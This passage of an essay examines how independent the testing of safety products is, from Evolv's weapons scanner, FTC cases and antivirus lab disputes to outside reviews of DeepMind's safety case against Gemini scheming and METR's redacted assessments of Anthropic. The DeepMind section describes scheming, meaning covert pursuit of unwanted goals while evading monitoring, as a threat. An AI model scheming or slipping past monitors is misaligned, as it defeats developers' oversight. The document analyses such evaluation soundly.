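Evolv's employees proposed other changes using tracked changes in a word processor. They struck out the conclusion that the scanner did not detect knives consistently and a reference to the score of 1.3. NCS4 told the BBC that it used tracked changes only to collect feedback and did not let Evolv edit the report directly. It told IPVM that it had altered no ratings and that the evaluators had approved every change to their own comments. Even if that account is accurate, Evolv approved the criteria before the exercise and commented on the findings afterwards. The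 definition of independent review used here rules out that arrangement, regardless of who approved the final text.

Evolv argued that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would give attackers a blueprint. Its web form, *NCS4 Full Report Request*, offers the full version under a non-disclosure agreement to security professionals responsible for deploying the scanner. The concern is reasonable, and guardrail vendors keep their attack prompts private for a similar reason. But it justifies withholding the types of knife, not the detection rate. BBC News reported the 42% figure without saying which knives the scanner had missed. NCS4's own evaluators had recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

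The university released the longer report by mistake, in response to a public records request from IPVM. When NBC Chicago later asked for a copy, the university refused. If a private laboratory had run the exercise, IPVM could not have used public records law to request the report, and it probably would not have leaked.

In March 2022, the school district in Utica, New York, bought Evolv's scanners for 13 schools as part of a $3.7 million system. On 31 October, a student carried a knife past the scanners at one of the schools and stabbed another student several times. The district replaced that school's scanners with ten metal detectors, but its superintendent said it could not afford to do the same at the other 12. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that Evolv's homepage promised "Weapons-Free Zones" until October 2022. The company changed this to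 "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones", replacing a claim that a test could disprove with one that is almost impossible to disprove by testing.

### Words such as "independent" and "validated"

Evolv described the NCS4 exercise as validation by a "fully independent third party". NCS4's director said its reports record observations and do not validate what a product can do.

In a February 2024 press release, Evolv listed the UK government's National Protective Security Authority among the testers that had found its scanner highly effective. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that the authority does not do this kind of testing. Evolv then changed its wording to say that a British company had "tested and validated" the scanner to the authority's standards. That company, Metrix NDT, confirmed that it had tested the scanner but said it was wrong to say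 it had validated it, because judging results was outside its remit.

In each case someone outside Evolv had run a test, but the wording added a verdict that the tester had not given. Small vendors can do the same with a phrase like "independently benchmarked", which may mean only that other people wrote the prompts. A customer can check by asking the tester what it concluded, who approved the criteria and whether the vendor saw a draft.

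In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, acted against Evolv, alleging that it had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. These goals conflict because a more sensitive scanner also flags more harmless items. According to the FTC, the scanners failed to detect weapons reliably at average settings, and when school officials raised the sensitivity after the Utica stabbing, the false alarm rate was 50%. A vendor that quotes detection at one setting and false alarms at another can publish two accurate figures that its scanner can't achieve at the same time.

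A second charge concerned the NCS4 report. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarised the charge as a failure by Evolv to disclose that it had helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored luncheons at NCS4's conferences. The charge shows that a company can get into legal trouble for misdescribing a tester's independence as well as its own product.

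Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or "testing, or the results of any testing" unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively. The order doesn't require them to be outsiders, so a careful self-evaluation could be enough.

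The evidence must also support the claim "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". A company that privately repeated a test, failing four times and passing once, could not rely on the pass alone. The order also requires Evolv to keep records and lets the FTC inspect them, so someone outside the company could find any failures.

### What a false claim costs

Legal penalties can make a claim more credible by giving the company a financial reason not to lie. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If a false claim brings in $200,000 of extra sales and has a 5% chance of being proved false, the penalty has to exceed $4 million to make lying unprofitable on average. Most two-person firms could not pay that, and could close down instead.

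The FTC did not fine Evolv. Ferguson explained in his statement that the agency had brought the case under a section of its statute that, since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, allows only injunctions against present or future violations, not repayment of past gains. The order did require Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but without a refund of past payments. It excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more after trying them. Ferguson thought even this remedy was at the very edge of the agency's authority, and another commissioner thought it went too far.

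Evolv's interim chief executive pointed out, in BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story*, that the company's settlement with the FTC involved no monetary relief and that the agency had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. Shareholders, however, had sued, alleging that the company exaggerated the scanner's performance and improperly booked revenue. In April 2026 they asked a court for initial approval of a $15 million settlement, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*. The business has kept growing, with 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

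The FTC's case against Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text, is closer to guardrails. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, according to the FTC complaint of April 2025. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of human and machine text. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), Workado claimed its accuracy applied to all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the detector was trained only on academic abstracts and ChatGPT output, not on the blog posts and Wikipedia entries that Workado advertised, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025).

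As with Sentinel, the percentage means little unless the vendor says what kind of text it applies to. The FTC's final order, approved later in 2025, bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

Texas settled a similar dispute in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical notes for hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate", meaning the rate of seriously false statements, of less than 1 in 100,000. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the state called the figure "likely inaccurate". Unlike the case against Workado, the state's case did not rest on a rival measurement that customers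 could compare with the claim.

Such a measurement would take a lot of work. If checkers find no errors in *n* notes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 notes without finding a severe error. The claim would also be weaker if Pieces counted errors per sentence. If a note had 20 sentences, 1 error in 100,000 sentences would mean 1 in 5,000 notes. By the same arithmetic, a guardrail vendor that promises to miss fewer than 1 attack in 1,000 would need to test about 3,000 attacks without a miss.

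The settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes, but the state imposed none. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing". The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one if Pieces asks.

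In all three cases, regulators mostly restricted what the company could say next. Such orders have some force, because a company that breaks one risks much heavier sanctions than it did the first time. But they do little to deter a first false claim, and they arrive late. About two years passed between the leak of the Evolv report and the FTC's action, and a guardrail vendor might replace its product several times in that period. The market around Evolv also remains hard to check. *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), a study for the EU Global Threats programme, found that many vendors of baggage-scanning software make great claims for it, and called for clearer standards of performance and testing.

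### Free tools and research claims

The law behind the FTC's cases covers deceptive acts "in or affecting commerce", a phrase the FTC (2024) also cites in a complaint against another company. A free guardrail isn't automatically exempt. If a vendor gives away a small model to attract buyers for a larger one, the accuracy figure on the free model's page is arguably advertising. A graduate student's detector, or a paper that reports a benchmark score with nothing for sale, is much further from commerce.

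Practical obstacles also make legal action over a free tool less likely. Someone who downloads one has no contract to cancel and no payment to recover, so has little reason to complain to a regulator or hire a lawyer. A solo researcher has no shareholders to sue over an inflated figure. A regulator with limited staff will usually go after a company that sells to hundreds of schools before it looks at a model description on Hugging Face. Open-source licences often disclaim all warranties, which makes a private lawsuit harder. An inflated figure can still cause harm, because a company may build the free detector into a product and pass the accuracy figure on to its own customers.

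Vague wording protects paid vendors too. "Industry-leading protection" is hard to prove false, and a vendor that doesn't mention failed tests may not have said anything a court could call untrue. A specific claim deserves more trust because the vendor takes a greater risk by making it. If a vendor says "We ran this benchmark three times, on these dates, and here are all three scores", it may be possible to check that against computer logs and the accounts of former employees. A customer can ask for such a claim in writing before buying.

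A vendor can go further and promise a refund if the guardrail fails a test on the customer's own prompts. Suppose the test passes 90% of working guardrails and 10% of those that don't work, as before, and the contract is worth $10,000. A vendor whose tool works would refund $1,000 on average, while one whose tool doesn't would refund $9,000. The promise costs much less for a vendor with a working tool, so a customer can learn something from it. A researcher who gives a detector away can't make this promise because there is no payment to refund.

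## What security product testing shows about paid and voluntary testers

A customer who distrusts a vendor's own figures can look for an outside test. Outside testers have assessed antivirus software for decades, along with the broader endpoint products that watch an organisation's computers for intruders. But the vendor controls the product, can make it hard for a tester to obtain, and can usually decide whether to take part. Disputes over control, access and participation have damaged some of the industry's best-known tests.

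### How an outside test works

The laboratory picks samples, which may be harmful files, web addresses or whole attacks, and checks that each is a real threat. It buys the products or gets them from the vendors, installs them, usually with default settings, and records what each one blocks. It also runs harmless programs to count false alarms.

Security product vendors may fund a test by paying an entry fee or commissioning the whole test, and laboratories may also sell their reports to buyers. Laboratories also sell vendors tests whose results stay private. In a public test, the laboratory publishes the results and vendors quote them in their advertising.

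In September 2025 SE Labs (2025), a British laboratory, tested seven endpoint products for businesses. Five scored 100% on every measure, the other two scored 99% and 97% overall, and all seven earned the AAA award. CrowdStrike (2025), whose product was one of the five, cited the result as evidence of its "industry-leading effectiveness". That claim is hard to reconcile with four rivals getting the same score. A buyer can learn from such a test that all seven products cope with the attacks used, but not which to choose.

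### Versions tuned for the test

In spring 2015, the laboratories AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin stripped the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 of its rankings for that year, and days later did the same to its competitor Tencent. Both had finished in the top six in AV-TEST's March results, according to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating, stripped of rankings* (2015).

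Qihoo's product contained four detection engines, including one of its own and one from another company, Bitdefender. The versions Qihoo sent to the laboratories had Bitdefender's engine on and Qihoo's off, while the public version had the reverse. The laboratories said the public settings would give considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. Customers could change the settings, but the laboratories explained in The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* that most never do, which is why most tests insist on the defaults.

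Qihoo denied any manipulation. According to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, the company said it had clearly declared the configuration when it submitted the software. It said it used its own engine in the public version because most of its users had devices with little computing power, and used Bitdefender's engine in the tests "to satisfy lab conditions". It also called the laboratories' standards outdated and too focused on Western users, and stopped taking part in their tests. But even on Qihoo's account, the product that earned the ranking ran a different engine from the one most customers were using, and declaring this to the laboratory did not inform customers who saw only the ranking.

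Qihoo in turn accused Tencent and another competitor, Baidu. The laboratories found flags naming test laboratories in both companies' products. The Register reported that they first dismissed the accusation because such flags can be legitimate, but they soon concluded that Tencent had tuned its product for the tests. They did not find that Baidu had done the same. Virus Bulletin said Tencent's optimisations gave ordinary users minimal benefit and could weaken their protection.

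The laboratories established the facts about Qihoo by comparing the version it had sent them with the public release. That comparison is harder for a guardrail that runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can recognise the tester's account and quietly give it a different threshold. A tester can guard against this by buying access through an ordinary customer and sending the same prompts through both accounts.

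### What the testing protocol requires

The industry has written rules about such conduct. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008, includes both vendors and testers. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) uses the term "golden sample" for a product specially prepared for a test. A vendor that registers as a "participant" must disclose any material difference between the version it submits and the one customers get, along with any feature it knows prevents accurate testing. No vendor may revise its product during a test specifically to affect the result.

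The laboratory must give notice at least five business days before the test starts. Its plan must state the test's purpose, the source of the samples and the scoring method. In its report, the laboratory must disclose who funded the test, how it obtained the products, what other services it sells to vendors, and any material conflicts of interest. A vendor can ask the laboratory to leave its product out, but the laboratory can refuse unless its plan allowed vendors to opt out. Participants can check how the laboratory configured their products and post comments on AMTSO's website, and the laboratory can reply once to each.

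Money can still affect the scores under these rules. A laboratory can't charge vendors for participant status, but it can reserve early access to the results, and the right to dispute them, for paying clients. Suppose two products each block 98 of 100 attacks, but the laboratory wrongly records three of each product's blocks as misses. If only one vendor pays to dispute its result, its score rises to 98 while the other's stays at 95. Disputes also tend to push scores up, because a vendor has no reason to report an attack that the laboratory wrongly credits it with blocking. The laboratory must disclose that some vendors had no access to the dispute process, but readers can't tell how much this affected the scores.

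AMTSO confirms that a test's process complied with the protocol, not that its results are accurate. The scheme is still in use. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) is the public register entry for a test of products from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Sophos and others, published in May 2026.

### The charge that vendors control the rules

AMTSO lists the 15 people who worked on the 2019 version, to show the group's "openness and balance". Ten worked for vendors and only two for testing laboratories. Two others worked for AMTSO itself and one for AppEsteem, a software certifier.

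NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, had already filed an antitrust suit against AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET in September 2018. SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry* reports NSS's claim that the vendors had agreed to boycott laboratories that didn't follow AMTSO's protocol. NSS said that testers were a small minority in AMTSO and that vendors had easily outvoted them when AMTSO adopted the protocol.

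The complaint also alleged that the vendors' licences purported to forbid competitive or comparative testing and to stop customers from lending their copies for it. A tester refused by a vendor could then not get the product from a customer either. Similar terms had been challenged by 2003, when a New York court barred Network Associates, which then sold McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers in its licence language not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. A vendor may not need a licence term to prevent testing, since most of the guardrail vendors that Palit and Woods asked for access didn't respond.

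The defendants disputed NSS's account. AMTSO denied every claim and pointed out that NSS was a member and that an NSS employee had helped write the standard. CrowdStrike called the suit baseless and described NSS as a "pay-to-play testing organization that obtains products through fraudulent means". In February 2017 CrowdStrike had sued unsuccessfully to stop NSS from publishing a test, saying that NSS's earlier private testing had lacked basic fact-checking. ESET complained that NSS had agreed to correct errors in its 2017 results but had not corrected them all publicly.

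The "pay-to-play" accusation was only partly fair. NSS charged vendors nothing to enter its group tests, but it earned money from paid tests and from selling reports. A free public test can still influence whether vendors buy private ones, which is a good reason for AMTSO's rule that laboratories disclose their other services.

NSS Labs dropped the case in December 2019 but kept the right to sue again (NSS Labs, 2019). It said that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure" and that vendors were working better with testers. The conspiracy claim never went to trial. A vendor that blocks a test may be hiding a weak product or objecting to a bad test, and customers often can't tell which. A tester can reduce the doubt by publishing the product's settings and logs so that outsiders can check the vendor's complaint.

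### Perfect scores from an unranked test

MITRE, an American non-profit, began its ATT&CK Evaluations in 2019. In each round it announces which hacking groups it will imitate, recreates their attacks step by step on a test network, and records how each product responds. It publishes all the results but doesn't rank the products. Vendors choose whether to enter. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) describes the exercise as "a kind of open-book test" in which vendors can adjust their tools along the way.

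Without an official ranking, vendors produced their own. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, but two competitors also reported 100% coverage. According to Techzine, those competitors, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, used a looser definition that counted any step the product detected, even if it only logged the activity without raising an alert. Anyone could read MITRE's data, but to compare the vendors' claims, a customer had to know which definition each advertisement used.

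In SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025), Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warns against trusting vendors that advertise 100% results. She says such a vendor has probably shown only the favourable parts of its results, used settings that would be unrealistic in practice, or treated the exercise as a competition. Techzine reports that in 2024 some vendors raised alerts for all kinds of background noise. Such settings would help detect every attack but would give a real security team more alerts than it could handle.

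The 2025 round also showed that a product with a perfect detection score can still raise hundreds of alerts or block harmless activity. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts in each detection scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds, though their software might hide some of these from users. In a separate test of only harmless activity, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked something, yet Sophos could still report 100% detection. Forrester says many security staff struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE doesn't say which outcomes are better.

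### Why vendors left

MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that ran the programme at the time, evaluated 30 products in 2023. Participation fell to 19 vendors in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Only eight of the 19 vendors on MITRE's 2024 list also appear on its 2025 list (MITRE, 2025), so 11 left and three joined.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among those that left, and all three said they wanted to concentrate on product development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Microsoft had used its result in its marketing as recently as December 2024. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part required a lot of staff time. He conceded that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard, and that it had let an annual forum lapse where vendors helped set the test's objectives.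 Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, which still took part in 2025, called the evaluations "vendor theater" because he thought vendors spent heavily on them to gain publicity rather than to improve security.

Some vendors may also have withdrawn because they feared a bad result. Techzine reports that about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps in 2024, while the average in 2025 was almost 100%. It concludes that the weaker participants had left. But SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had both advertised perfect or near-perfect results in earlier rounds, so poor performance doesn't obviously explain why they left. The scores are also hard to compare across years because MITRE imitates different attackers each time. Still, when testing is voluntary, the average score can rise because poor performers leave, even if no product improves.

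According to the economic theory of disclosure, customers should treat a vendor's silence as bad news. That inference is weaker when three large companies withdraw from a test within three months and give similar reasons. Customers then have little reason to think worse of any one of them, so each can stay away with little harm to its reputation.

MITRE responded by trying to win the vendors back, and created an advisory council in February 2026. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti invites contributors to help shape the design, objectives and metrics of the 2026 round. This could make the test more realistic and persuade vendors to return, but it also gives the companies under test more say in how MITRE tests them. One vendor, Field Effect (2026), announced in May that it would take part in that year's evaluations.

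Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have meanwhile signed up for PIVOT, a six-month programme at SE Labs whose results are due in January 2027. The programme follows each attack from start to finish to distinguish products that stop it from those that detect it without stopping it. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication, a check on the laboratory that few paid tests have. But SE Labs ran the pilot privately, so vendors could learn how they would do before the public test.

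Palo Alto Networks also earned one of the nine certificates in AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026). AV-Comparatives names only the products that pass and gives the other vendors private feedback. This gives vendors more reason to enter, since a failure isn't made public. But if a product isn't on the list, customers can't tell whether it failed or never entered.

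### A repair for paid auditing

In antivirus testing, vendors can favour lenient laboratories, and laboratories that need their business have a reason to oblige. A field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing who hires, pays and checks the tester can make a large difference. There, a second measurement could show whether the auditor had told the truth.

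Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Despite these rules, plants could often buy an audit for less than the measurements would have cost.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator, which changed the audit system for 233 randomly chosen plants and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant (about $900), enough to cover the average cost of the work. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees. Staff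 from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A 20% chance of a check strongly deters an auditor who cheats often. If an audit team falsifies one reading at each of 15 plants, the most it may audit in a year, the chance that nobody checks any of those readings is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

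Under the old system, auditors clearly invented some of their data. For airborne particles, they reported that 73% of plants were just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it. In repeat measurements, only 19% of plants fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit. The table shows results for all pollutants late in the second year, calculated from estimates by Duflo and colleagues.

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | Gap |
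|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants in the new one, where the client no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their work. So honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't explain the whole improvement.

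The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still get work by being known as lenient. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking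 in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Guardrail vendors could pay into a similar fund, which would assign each of them a laboratory at random for a fixed fee. A second laboratory could then repeat the test more easily than in Gujarat, because saved prompts don't change from day to day as a factory's emissions do. If the vendor keeps the version and settings the same, the second laboratory can repeat every case instead of a fifth.

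But Gujarat's auditors knew what to measure because the law listed the pollutants and set limits. Guardrail testers have no agreed set of attacks, so the second laboratory would also need to write some prompts.

Gujarat could also compel plants to take part by threatening to close them and cut off their water and electricity, yet 26% to 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. A guardrail fund would have no such power, so the vendors with the most to hide could decline to join unless large customers or online marketplaces refused to accept untested tools.

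## Outside review of AI safety claims: what it finds and who can get it

Gujarat's auditors measured pollutants against a legal limit, but a large AI developer's safety claim is often a long, structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers call this a safety case, and a reviewer has to judge whether its evidence supports the conclusion.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published the year before. DeepMind's researchers had argued that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want. They reasoned that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do this, and would need to understand its own situation, such as how people monitor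 it. Their tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

### What six outsiders found in DeepMind's argument

The six reviewers each worked on the case about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They relied on published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

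Many of the gaps were in definitions. DeepMind had not said how much harm counts as severe, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: a single incident that costs over $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. DeepMind had limited its case to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. They also couldn't tell whether the "AI model" included the tools and software around it. DeepMind's researchers presumably knew what they meant, so they would have found these gaps hard to see.

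The reviewers also checked the support for each step. One premise was that human employees under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

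Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were also accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can fail, but they don't show that a model working against its developers could get past DeepMind's controls. Still, the CrowdStrike outage alone shows that the premise needs better support than an analogy.

The reviewers rated DeepMind's tests as moderate evidence that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but weak evidence that it lacks such stealth in real use. They ran no tests themselves, so they could only point out that a gap might exist between the two. Liu could demonstrate a similar gap for Sentinel by running it on other attacks.

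The reviewers applied the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a safety case supports a decision to operate something dangerous. They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used its Gemini safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. If it was research, some of their complaints, such as the lack of numerical risk targets, are much weaker. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which counters the builder's bias but made them unlikely to find no problems. They did not conclude that Gemini was dangerous, and they praised DeepMind for making its argument unusually explicit.

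The review also contains a small self-evaluation. The paper reports that Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, "enabled us to successfully surface important concerns". Robin Bloomfield, one of the authors, helped create that method, and no second team reviewed the case without it. According to an appendix, many of the concerns were already evident when the members first read DeepMind's paper on their own. That first reading isn't a fair comparison either, because they had studied the method the week before. It does suggest that a few careful readers can find a lot before the long structured analysis begins.

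### How the reviewers would run the next one

Much of the advice from Barrett and colleagues aims to keep reviewers from adopting the developer's view of the problem. Reviewers should work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's list, and write down their own opinions before discussing them. They can also write a "counter-case", an argument that the system isn't safe enough, for the developer to answer. Two members also tried to weigh formally how strongly each test result supported the claim. They found that the exercise sharpened their thinking but produced no directly useful output.

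The developer should define the harm, describe the system and who will use it, and give a date or event after which the case no longer holds. DeepMind had said its case covered "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. If some evidence must stay confidential, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

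The reviewers lost time because they lacked contact with DeepMind. They couldn't ask for its description of the system or its analysis of the risks, so they wrote their own. They say that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing documents.

### Checking, re-testing and auditing

A reviewer who sees only the published argument can find undefined terms and weak inferences, but will seldom find a result that the developer recorded wrongly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had more information when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the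 model, but the sample was small and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported that conclusion. The report also relied heavily on internal test suites and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

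As METR's tests show, a reviewer can reject an argument by reading it but needs new evidence to judge whether its conclusion is true. Liu and the Edinburgh researchers produced such evidence for guardrails. Re-testing also has limits, because the tester must be able to obtain the product and usually can't find out how many earlier runs the builder discarded.

An auditor with access to internal records could find those runs. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for the developers of the most capable models would include training processes, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff. The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

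| Assurance level | What the auditor can offer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier developers |
| 2 | A view of risks across the company, with more internal information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
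| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the best current review depends partly on the developer's honesty. Higher levels of review would need new technology as well as better contracts.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, since a model or its settings can change within days. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and there would be a waiting period for people moving between audit firms and AI companies. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. Evolv's comments on the draft report about its scanner show how hard it is to tell correction from influence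 when the correspondence stays private.

### Who controls the evidence

METR's next project at Anthropic tested how much independence a reviewer keeps when working inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data. Their main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

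Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company used this right to redact a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can still see an analysis of benchmark scores, which puts the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of doing the same analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR prefers a figure near 2 partly because of evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

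Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster, which is a serious reason if rapid progress is itself a danger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wished for fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. But Anthropic decided what was too sensitive to publish, and it also benefits commercially from keeping that information secret.

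The contract did give readers some protection. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Schools that read the short version of the report on Evolv's scanner had no such warning.

Anthropic also controlled the inquiry in other ways. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company could decline individual requests for information. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check, before METR had reached any conclusion on it, of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

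METR took no payment for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the company to invite it back, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Antivirus laboratories have had a similar problem with vendors that refuse to supply their products.

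Despite these limits, METR learned something that outsiders without its access could not. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had boosted the company's research by a factor of less than two. METR also read a private version, which was less certain. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

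METR only partly meets the definition of independent review used here. It meets the requirement for the verdict, because it kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but not the one for evidence, because Anthropic could overrule its decisions about what to publish.

### The pledge to embed evaluators

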